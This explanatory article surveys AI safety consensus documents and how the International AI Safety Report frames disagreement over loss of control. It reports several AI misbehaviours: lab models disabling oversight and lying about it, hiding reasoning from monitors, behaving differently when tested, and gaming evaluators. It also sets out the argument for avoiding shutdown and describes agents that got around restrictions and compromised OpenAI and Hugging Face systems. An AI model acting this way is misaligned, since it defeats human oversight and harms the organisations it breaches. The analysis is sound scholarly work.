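# Expert consensus statements on AI safety priorities

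## What is an AI safety consensus statement?

An AI safety consensus statement is a document in which a group of experts states what they broadly agree on about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, or about what people should do or study in response. An early one was the open letter on research priorities that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in January 2015. Few others followed until March 2023, when the same institute published a letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Since then experts have issued several statements a year.

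Four sets of documents now matter most: the International AI Safety Report (the Report), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs; the Singapore Consensus on research priorities; the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (the Dialogues), a series of meetings between senior scientists, mainly Chinese and Western; and the first output of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI (the UN Panel).

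### The basic terms

Nearly all of these documents concern general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide range of tasks or that people can adapt to do so. One example is a chatbot that can draft contracts and debug programs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) excludes the software that steers self-driving cars because it is not general-purpose. In the latest edition of the Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also count models that predict the structure of proteins as general-purpose, because biologists can adapt them to other tasks, such as finding where a small molecule will bind.

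Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel, 2026) cites laboratory cases in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Misalignment is fairly easy to identify in those cases because the developers had written the instructions down. It is harder to identify in others because the people whose intentions count can want different things. For example, a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusion may be doing what the user asked but the opposite of what its developer and the user's family want.

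Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) might copy itself onto rented servers in several countries and keep running after its developer switches off the original. An escape alone does not meet the definition. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, the US congressman Gottheimer (2026) referred to models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. That is a serious failure of containment, but it would count as loss of control only if nobody could readily stop the models afterwards.

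A threat model describes how harm would come about, including who or what causes it, by which steps, and how fast. In one, a person with little training downloads an AI model, removes its safeguards, obtains laboratory instructions for a pathogen, orders the DNA from a supplier that does not screen its orders, and releases the pathogen, all within months. In another, an AI company hands more and more of its safety testing to AI systems over a year or two, until no human there can tell whether the tests still work. Screening DNA orders would help a good deal against the first threat but do nothing about the second. Casper and Mindermann's summary for policymakers describes threat models as ways to anticipate what attackers might do. Bengio and colleagues define threat modelling to include harm with no attacker behind it. Their wider definition is more useful because experts disagree most about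 that kind of harm.

A person's worldview, meaning their beliefs about how AI will develop and which harms matter most, largely determines which threat models they take seriously. This explains the interest in robust measures, which give acceptable results under every threat model that people take seriously. Incident reporting, which requires companies to tell an authority about serious failures, is a plausible candidate because the reports would be useful whether the harm came from criminals, an ordinary malfunction or a misaligned agent.

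Releasing a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone download and run it, is a poor candidate. Someone who mainly fears that a few firms will own all the powerful AI has reason to welcome the release. Someone who mainly fears bioterrorism has reason to dread it, because nobody can recall the weights and users can remove the safeguards. Note that "acceptable" is a modest standard, and a robust measure can be nobody's first choice. (Bengio and colleagues use "robustness" differently, for an AI system's property of behaving safely in many circumstances.)

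### Three kinds of document

These texts are of three kinds, and what a person commits to by putting their name to one depends on the kind. Journalists and politicians often cite them all in the same way, as what "the experts" think.

In an evidence assessment, a panel reviews existing research and describes what it shows, including where it is thin or disputed. The Report is the main example. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no specific policy recommendations. The UN Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 is another example. The Panel's 40 members describe their mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

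The two assessments cover partly different subjects. Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition of the Report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left wider social effects to bodies such as the UN Panel, whose subjects include agriculture, education and child safety. Their leadership overlaps, since Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

A research agenda sets out which open questions scientists should work on first. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, which over 100 experts from 11 countries attended, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The 2026 revision had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann call it a complement to the Report and "not a policy document", and they exclude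 all AI policy research. A scientist can consistently put better safety tests at the top of a research list and oppose any law requiring companies to run them. The agenda is not entirely separate from policy, though, because the contributors also hope that their list will guide funding and support policy development.

The signatories of a joint appeal ask someone to act. The shortest such appeal is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023 that calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

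The International Dialogues on AI Safety produce longer appeals. Bengio started them in October 2023 with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens them to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival blocs discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Signatories at the fifth meeting called on states to commit to work together to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The groups are small, ranging from 19 signatories at the first meeting to 32 at the fourth, according to the lists in the Dialogues' *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

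Other appeals seek many signatories. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) reports a call by scientists and politicians for global "red lines", which are capabilities, behaviours or uses of AI that nobody should ever permit, such as using AI to launch nuclear weapons. In October 2026, some 400 scientists asked for an international oversight body (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*, The News International, 2026). The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) all work for the companies that build the most advanced AI.

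### Why governments wanted them

The official documents began with the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, 29 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the most capable AI systems, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it. Under the narrow mandate set out in the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Bengio and his writers were to summarise the best existing research, identify priorities for further research and publish before the next summit. They were not to produce new material or make policy or regulatory recommendations. An interim version followed in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition was ready for the Paris summit in February 2025 (UK government, 2025).

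Ministers had a practical use for such a text. According to a government statement to the UK Parliament, those at the summit agreed to base future decisions on AI safety on appropriate evidence, but they did not have enough of it. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects comes in slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench a rule that does not work, and one that waits may act only after harm has occurred. A shared assessment does not remove the dilemma, but it spares each government from having to establish alone what is known. Many could not do so anyway, since most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the UN Panel.

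The idea was older than the summit. In July 2023, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed a "Commission on Frontier AI" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The commission would establish a scientific position on the technology's opportunities and risks. They compared it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. Bengio, one of the co-authors, later wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC had inspired his own report. The IPCC has been the usual comparison ever since.

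The comparison has limits. Ho and colleagues expected their commission to struggle because there was little scientific research on advanced AI to assess and because states would try to politicise the work. Climate scientists can draw on long records of temperature and sea level, but Bengio and colleagues had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis for risks that may arise from future AI systems. The evidence also becomes outdated quickly. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and by July 2026 Casper and Mindermann were describing a marked rise in cyber capabilities in a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

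The table lists the main documents. The figures in its fourth column are not comparable, because writing part of a long assessment takes much more work than signing a letter.

| Date | Document | Convener or signing group | Number of experts | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Open letter on research priorities | Future of Life Institute | Thousands of signatures, not all from experts | Joint appeal with a research agenda attached |
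| March 2023 | Letter asking for a six-month pause | Future of Life Institute | Tens of thousands of signatures, many not from experts | Joint appeal |
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction risk | Center for AI Safety | Hundreds, with other public figures | Joint appeal |
| October 2023 to 2026 | Five statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety | Four founding scientists; later the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit | 19 to 32 at each of the first four meetings | Joint appeal |
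| May 2024, January 2025, February 2026 | The Report, latest edition by Bengio and colleagues | UK government, on the Bletchley mandate | About 100 or more for each full edition | Evidence assessment |
| May 2025, July 2026 | Singapore Consensus, latest edition by Casper and Mindermann | Singapore | Over 100 for each edition | Research agenda |
| September 2025 | Call for global red lines, as reported by Jackson | The Future Society, a nonprofit, and partners | Over 200, with politicians | Joint appeal |
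| July 2026 | Preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly | 40 | Evidence assessment |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees of AI companies | 1,171, and over 1,300 by early August | Joint appeal |
| October 2026 | Appeal for a global oversight body, as reported by The News International | Scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio | About 400 | Joint appeal |

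### Agreement among people who disagree

Experts have not settled the main questions about AI risk, despite the many consensus documents on the subject. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, though many others did not express this view. Governments and companies have to make decisions in the meantime, so people who disagree about the danger need to find measures they can all accept.

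*Pacing the Frontier* is a good example of a consensus statement. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes this as a request for the ability to hit the brakes if needed, and notes that the signatories do not agree with each other.

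Their published comments support this. Shengjia Zhao thinks the leading companies are very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Dawn Song points to agents that already find and exploit flaws in real software. Laura Weidinger says that if AI proves as transformative as electricity, the world should be deliberate about how it arrives. Someone who expects to need a way to slow AI development next year and someone who doubts it will ever be used can both have good reasons to sign this text.

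It is harder to say how much such agreement is worth. Support from people with such different worldviews may be a sign that the measure is robust and will prove useful whichever of them is right. But the tools for a pause may also be easy to endorse when nobody has said who would use them or when, and the signatories may have split over a text that did. Even if the measure is robust, a person who thinks catastrophe is likely on the present course could accept it as better than nothing and still think that the time to pause is now. The number of signatures doesn't show whether the measures everyone can accept are the best ones available.

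## Is agreeing on the evidence the same as agreeing on what to do?

Two people can accept every finding in a report and still want opposite laws, because the choice of a law also depends on how much harm they will tolerate and who they think should pay to prevent it. Descriptive consensus is agreement on what the evidence shows and what is still in dispute. Prescriptive consensus is agreement on what people should do, fund or forbid. Most of the documents contain some of each, and their authors' labels only roughly indicate how much.

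### From a finding to a recommendation

Experts make four kinds of claim in these documents: findings, evidence gaps, research priorities and recommendations. The tests that AI companies run on models before release can illustrate all four.

Tests of AI models do not reliably predict how the models will behave in use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They cite a study that trained language models to sound warmer. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models did. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists several reasons why tests mislead. A model may have memorised published answers, many tests have become too easy to separate a strong model from a stronger one, and some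 models can detect when they are being tested. Even this finding involves a judgment about how reliable a test needs to be. A test that is good enough for choosing a translation app may be far too weak for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. But the judgment is a small one that people with very different politics can share.

An evidence gap is something that nobody knows yet and somebody needs to know. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Singapore Consensus* that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. They cited a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. There are many unknowns about AI, and calling this one a gap implies that the answer matters, in this case to whoever decides whether a model is safe to release.

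Setting a research priority goes beyond accepting a finding because it means ranking some work above other work that needs the same money and skilled people. Casper and Mindermann want researchers to bring test results closer to real-world behaviour, build tests that still work when a model recognises them, and give outside testers secure access. Someone who accepts the finding but expects models to see through any test before long might spend the money on containing them instead.

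The same finding can support several recommendations. If experts agree that AI companies' safety tests are unreliable, a government could require independent tests as well, or forbid releases until the tests improve. It could also keep tests out of the law, on the ground that an unreliable pass is worse than none, and spend the money on helping hospitals and power grids withstand failures.

More evidence may not settle whether to release a model. Suppose, using invented figures, that two officials agree that a model which has passed its tests still has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion accident. They also agree that a six-month delay would remove the danger but cost $500 million in lost benefits. One official multiplies 2% by $10 billion, gets an expected loss of $200 million and approves the release. The other thinks harm to people who never chose to use the model should count three times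 as much, gets $600 million and holds the model back. A better estimate of the 2% might lead them to the same decision, but they would still disagree about how much that harm should count.

Bommasani (2025) makes a similar distinction in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. He argues that scientists can try to agree on which tests are trustworthy and what they cost to run, but that deciding how heavy a burden to put on companies goes beyond science.

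### How the authors describe their own documents

Bengio and colleagues stay closest to pure description. They make no specific policy recommendations, call their survey of risk management practices descriptive, and note that their advisory panel gave only technical feedback. Bommasani, who also helped write the Report, classes it as a synthesis of evidence. He thinks it can identify where scientists already agree, but that producing new agreement takes a separate process of debate, which AI policy lacked when he wrote, before the UN Panel existed.

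The UN Panel's members make the same promise to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", but in practice they offer mild proposals as well as findings. They write that "proactive investment is needed" because current AI systems reflect so few of the world's languages and cultures. They also suggest that governments could build capacity by setting up national AI safety institutes, and that a Global Fund on AI, which the UN Secretary-General has proposed, may help countries pool resources.

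Casper and Mindermann's agenda is prescriptive by design, since a list of research priorities is advice about what to fund. They call it "not a policy document", meaning that it gives advice about research and not law, but they do not quite keep to that. They sort their priorities by policy area under the heading "Implications for policymakers". They also write in their summary that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms to make developers use them, which is a call for policy, though it leaves open which policy. On child safety, they consider the science comparatively mature and see adoption as one of the main obstacles, so research is only part of what they are asking for.

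The scientists who sign the Dialogues' statements recommend openly, and they address governments by name or as a group.

### The evidence dilemma

A text that makes no recommendations can still favour some policies. The clearest example is the evidence dilemma, the idea that governments must choose between acting too early and acting too late.

Both errors are hard to avoid. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Evidence is also scarce, and waiting alone will not fix this, because scientists cannot yet explain why a model produces a particular output and companies keep much of what they know about their models private.

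Rules based on computing power show how acting early can go wrong. A Biden administration executive order required US developers to report certain safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold used to indicate how dangerous the model might be. Developers have since made models more capable by giving them more computing power when they answer questions. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may weaken thresholds based on training alone. According to Bommasani, researchers disagree about whether such thresholds were ever a good proxy for risk.

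In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards instead of waiting for conclusive evidence. Waiting would have been dangerous because that evidence might have come from an attack.

The dilemma has changed from one document to the next. Tegmark and colleagues repeated both halves of it in 2025 and then went straight to a remedy, writing that transparency infrastructure and early risk assessment are key. The UN Panel's members give only one half in the executive summary of their report, writing that policymakers need evidence but that it may be too late to act by the time it exists. They do not mention there that acting too soon has drawbacks.

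At the launch of that report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported. He was free to give this advice, which the Panel was not allowed to give. But the public may not distinguish his advice from the Panel's scientific findings, and the UN's own publicity does little to clarify the difference. *AI explained*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), describes the Panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory" under the subtitle "Why the world needs to act now".

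Even the balanced version of the dilemma favours certain policies. If the problem is a lack of evidence, the natural response seems to be measures that produce it, such as incident reporting and access for outside testers. Bommasani thinks people who disagree about which risks matter most can still agree on better measurement, and he is probably right about most of them. But someone who thinks there is no serious danger to find may see the dilemma as an excuse for endless paperwork, while someone who thinks the evidence is already sufficient may see it as a way to delay action.

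### Advice in small doses

Bengio and colleagues also come close to giving advice in the passages headed "Challenges for policymakers". On jobs, they write that a central challenge will be supporting workers without stalling productivity growth. They add that policymakers "can" monitor AI adoption, wages and employment to adjust their responses. Although "can" is weaker than "should", most readers will take it as a recommendation. They also assume that governments want both protected workers and rising productivity. Most do, but the dispute is over how much of one to give up for the other, which Bengio and colleagues don't address.

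Their discussion of competition goes a little further, warning of a mismatch between companies' incentives and "socially optimal levels" of risk mitigation. Economists use this language routinely, but judging what is optimal for society requires deciding whose losses count and how much.

The authors make their largest judgment before any of this, when they choose their topics. Bengio and colleagues concentrated on emerging risks in 2026 because, they write, the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited. That is a respectable reason, but someone who cared most about well-documented harms would have chosen differently.

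### Should the authors try to be neutral?

The main argument for neutrality is that it protects the authors' credibility. If scientists report that models can recognise when they are being tested and add that governments should license AI companies, a government that dislikes licensing has more reason to attack the science than if they had reported only the finding.

Politics can also change faster than the evidence. Bommasani contrasts two US vice presidents. Kamala Harris told the 2023 summit that the full spectrum of AI risk needed attention, while JD Vance told the 2025 Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In 2025, the US government could easily have discarded a report that recommended what it had wanted in 2023. The UN Panel took its own formula from the IPCC, which has long used it.

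One can object that neutrality is impossible, because choosing topics is already a value judgment. On this view, claiming to be neutral makes matters worse, because readers can dispute an explicit recommendation but may not notice that a topic was left out. Aiming for consensus can also introduce bias. Bommasani reports a criticism that IPCC reports may play down extreme possibilities because climate scientists agree most easily on numerical estimates of expected outcomes. He notes that AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks.

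Defenders of neutrality can answer that choosing a question does not determine the answer. Bengio and colleagues put job losses in their chapter on risks, but reported that studies in Denmark and the United States had found no effect on total employment. Other studies, however, found falling demand for younger workers in some occupations. Authors can also explain why they chose their topics, as Bengio's team did.

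These answers rebut the charge that the findings are rigged, but they do not show that the documents are free of values. Authors can stay neutral about particular laws, and probably benefit from doing so, but they have to take a position on which problems deserve attention.

Distance from governments also has drawbacks. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke warns that too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, but that complete isolation can make the findings irrelevant to policymakers. Oweke formerly represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the talks that set up the Panel, that bloc wanted governments to have some link to the Panel's administration and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

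### What have governments done with the documents?

Governments and the UN have announced plans to use these reports. In forewords to the 2026 Report, the UK's AI minister called it an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders, and an Indian minister wrote that it should help countries shape national strategies. The UN released the *Preliminary Report* of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The aim was to give participants a common scientific starting point, according to the report's web page. The Panel's next annual report will inform a second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Lawyers at the firm Covington predicted on their blog, Inside Privacy, that the evidence in the 2026 Report would become a reference point for several regulatory initiatives, but did not name any.

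None of this shows that a document changed a rule. Bengio and colleagues note that since January 2025 China, the EU and the United States have called for and begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. The first full edition of the Report appeared the same month, but the timing is weak evidence that it influenced those measures. A law that cites the Report would be better evidence, as would an official's statement that it changed a draft.

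The documents' influence on one another is easier to trace. Tegmark and colleagues modelled the structure of the 2025 Singapore Consensus on the Report and credited the Report with the term "evidence dilemma", which the UN Panel now uses too. This influence is less impressive because Bengio helped to plan the Singapore document and co-chairs the Panel.

The IPCC gets some of its influence by letting governments help shape the text. Governments go through its summary for policymakers line by line, though the scientists can veto changes, and once governments have endorsed the summary, they are not supposed to reopen its contents in UN climate talks. Bengio's writers and the UN Panel had full discretion over what they published, which kept governments from editing the science but also means that no government is bound to accept the findings.

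A consensus that only describes the evidence could still gain legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate them with protocols "reflecting the state of the art", and Bommasani points out that scientists have not agreed on what the state of the art is. If experts agreed on which tests to trust, regulators could require companies to use those tests, even if the experts had made no recommendations.

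## How does the International AI Safety Report describe disagreement over loss of control?

The International AI Safety Report describes the disagreement by listing what "some experts" and "others" believe. It does not name the experts, say how many hold each view, or attach a probability to words such as "likely". These omissions matter more for loss of control than for most subjects in the Report because, according to the Report, experts disagree more about the probability of loss of control than about that of several other AI risks.

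### How the wording changed

The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), sorted experts into three groups by their views on loss of control. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), kept the groups but changed one word. The report cut the list to two groups in February 2026.

| Edition | Views on how likely loss of control is | What the writers said about AI systems at the time |
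|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Implausible; likely; or a low-likelihood risk that deserves consideration because it would be so severe | Experts broadly agree that they pose no significant risk |
| January 2025 | Implausible; likely; or a modest-likelihood risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe | Experts agree that they are not capable enough to create a meaningful risk |
| October and November 2025 (short updates) | None listed | Some can tell when they are in a test, mostly in laboratory studies |
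| February 2026 | Implausible; or likely enough to merit attention because it would be so severe | They pose no immediate risk |

The International AI Safety Report does not explain why "low" became "modest". It does report some progress between the two editions on the capabilities an AI system would need to escape control, which could justify a higher estimate. "Modest" may also have seemed a fairer word for what these experts had believed all along.

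The International AI Safety Report changed how it used the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. The 2024 version noted that the statement did not explicitly refer to loss of control. The January 2025 version said that loss of control was among the concerns that had led people to sign it. Both claims can be true, but the later version uses the statement as evidence of concern about loss of control, which the earlier version had cautioned against.

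The late-2025 key updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* covered new evidence rather than expert opinion. In the first, published in October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) described models that noticed they were being tested and changed their behaviour. They thought this might raise the risk of people losing control of a model after its release, but stressed that most of the evidence came from laboratories. The second key update, published in November, dealt with safeguards. It mentioned "significant disagreement" about whether current approaches are sufficient, again without saying who disagrees.

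The February 2026 list is shorter and groups experts who expect humanity to lose control of AI with those who think this is improbable but worth guarding against. The January 2025 list showed that both kinds of expert existed. That distinction was useful because the first might want companies to stop building more capable systems, while the second might be content with a larger research budget.

### Capability, propensity and deployment

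Most of the discussion of loss of control in the 2026 International AI Safety Report concerns three conditions that would all have to hold for it to happen, and the list of views is only a small part. AI systems would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The January 2025 edition had only the first two as main factors, and treated the environment as affecting how much capability a system would need.

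The capabilities relevant to loss of control include an AI system's ability to plan over long periods, deceive people, evade monitoring and copy itself. Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough for humans to lose control. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The study shows that those models were capable of this behavior, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do unprompted, because the instruction more or less gave them permission to ignore the rules.

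Propensity is harder to study. A person could tell an AI system to escape control, and a few people might want to. The January 2025 edition quotes an unnamed founding figure of modern machine learning as saying that "we should not resist succession" by AI. Most researchers worry more about unintended misalignment. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as in an experiment where feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from good feedback. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

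The 2025 edition also sets out a theoretical argument at more length. Most goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interfere, so a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so once it has been switched off. Some mathematical models support this argument, but the report notes that important ones assume a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in any possible way, whereas real developers have a good deal of influence over what their systems learn. Experts disagree about how much influence developers will have over more capable systems, and the evidence is mixed. More capable systems seem better at exploiting flaws in the feedback they get, yet human feedback has greatly reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive answers.

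The deployment environment covers how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to copy itself, whereas an agent with access to cloud computing has many more. Companies can limit access and permissions, but this takes time and money, and competition gives them a reason to do it less thoroughly.

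All three conditions have to hold, so a skeptic needs to doubt only one. Bengio and colleagues report that some skeptics think AI will never have the necessary capabilities, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The second argument holds only if monitoring keeps working as systems improve. One promising method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the November 2025 update cites research in which models penalised for suspicious reasoning learned to hide it and still misbehaved.

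The three conditions also help explain why experts disagree so widely. Suppose, using invented figures, that a worried expert gives each condition a 60% chance and a skeptical one gives each 10%. If the conditions were independent, the worried expert would put the chance of all three at about 22% and the skeptic at 0.1%, so a sixfold difference on each condition would become a more than 200-fold difference in the result. The conditions are probably not independent, since companies tend to give more capable systems more access, so multiplying may understate the risk. The International AI Safety Report does not include such a calculation.

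All of this concerns active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions and stop checking them, because the systems are too fast or too opaque, or because people have come to trust them. For example, a government might let AI systems assess benefit claims and later dismiss the staff who knew how to review the results. This could happen without any system deceiving anyone. The 2025 report discusses passive loss of control in the main text and acknowledges that it has received particularly little study. The 2026 report mentions it in a footnote and covers part of it in a section on human autonomy. An expert who mainly fears this kind of gradual handover is therefore hard to place in either group.

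The claim that current systems pose no immediate risk rests almost entirely on their limited capabilities. Bengio and colleagues argued that AI systems had shown the relevant behaviours mainly in laboratories, where they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. To escape control, a system would need to combine several capabilities over a long period in the real world, which no system could do when they wrote. They also said that the relevant capabilities were improving, so they did not intend the claim to be permanent.

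### What the wording leaves out

Readers do learn from this format that the disagreement is real, that experts broadly agreed about the systems of the day, and which questions divide them. The most useful sentence may be in the 2025 edition, which said that if AI progress turned out to be extremely rapid, nobody could rule out systems capable of escaping control within several years, and that otherwise such systems were unlikely in that time. This is useful because it depends on the pace of progress, which people can check, unlike what "some experts" think.

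But the list of views would be little help to a government deciding how much to spend on the problem. "Some consider it implausible" would be equally accurate if 5% of experts thought so or 60%. "Likely" could mean a one in three chance or near certainty. The time frames are also unclear. The 2025 summary refers to the next several years, but the 2026 edition gives no date for either group's view. Someone who thinks loss of control is implausible by 2030 and likely by 2070 could fit into both groups.

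The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) cites six works for the view that human extinction is plausible and four for the view that catastrophic outcomes are not, so readers can look up who wrote them. The number of citations does not show how many experts hold each view. The official record of dissent adds little, because the only named dissenter in the 2024 edition, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, objected to its negative tone and to omissions, not to its account of loss of control.

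There are reasonable arguments for leaving numbers out. The 2024 report said that no agreed method existed for assessing the likelihood of loss of control, and that scientists' opinions cannot replace research. A precise percentage might also make a guess look like a measurement.

People guessing about loss of control may also have different things in mind. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries offer enough support for a common definition that people can act on. The lack of one is already a practical problem because California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify and report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk to assess and mitigate.

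The International AI Safety Report could still have included the existing surveys and explained their flaws. A number labeled as unreliable would help readers more than leaving them to guess what "likely" means.

### What surveys and forecasters add

The largest survey found that many AI researchers share this worry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% on two versions of the question and 10% on a version that asked specifically about humans being unable to control advanced AI. Mentioning control seems to have raised people's estimates, even though losing control is only one way the disaster could happen and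 so should have had a lower probability. This suggests that many respondents did not have a settled estimate. Most of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety concepts and their reactions to common arguments. The experts fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the coffee robot argument, and the least worried experts were the least familiar with such concepts.

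Field concludes that safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic ideas. That may well help, but the survey does not show that ignorance causes skepticism. People who find the subject far-fetched have little reason to learn its vocabulary, while people who are already worried will pick it up.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes an experiment that gives some reason to doubt that explanation alone would reduce the disagreement much. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger of AI and had them spend weeks reading, debating and making forecasts together. The concerned participants were all specialists, while most of the skeptics were "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned group's median estimate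 of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. The gap is about as wide as in the invented example above.

Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants then looked for "cruxes", meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would discover that an AI system could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The groups were much closer on the risk of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which included major population decline and very low well-being as well as extinction. The skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%.

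The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so its results don't show what experts in general believe. They suggest that much of the dispute is about speed and about how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs. If so, the Report may be a little optimistic in suggesting that research is gradually advancing the debate. Better experiments can show what an AI system did, but skeptical and worried readers may draw different lessons from the same result.

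### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

A real case soon tested this. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around restrictions and compromised parts of both OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face's, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had already written in its July report that there were no scientific guarantees that AI agents would follow instructions, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. In September, its members published a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which drew on disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026),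 Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

These are the three conditions from the February edition of the Report. Bengio helps lead both groups, so the Panel's use of the same framework is not independent support for it. The incident is new evidence, though, and weakens the argument that misaligned behaviour appears only when researchers try to provoke it.

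It is less clear how far the agents met the capability condition, since people stopped them. They could pursue their goals, but that takes less capability than defeating attempts to regain control. The Panel's definition of loss of control is also broader than the Report's. It covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, even if they might regain control later at a reasonable cost. One could therefore argue that the incident came close to loss of control by the Panel's definition but was far from it by the Report's.

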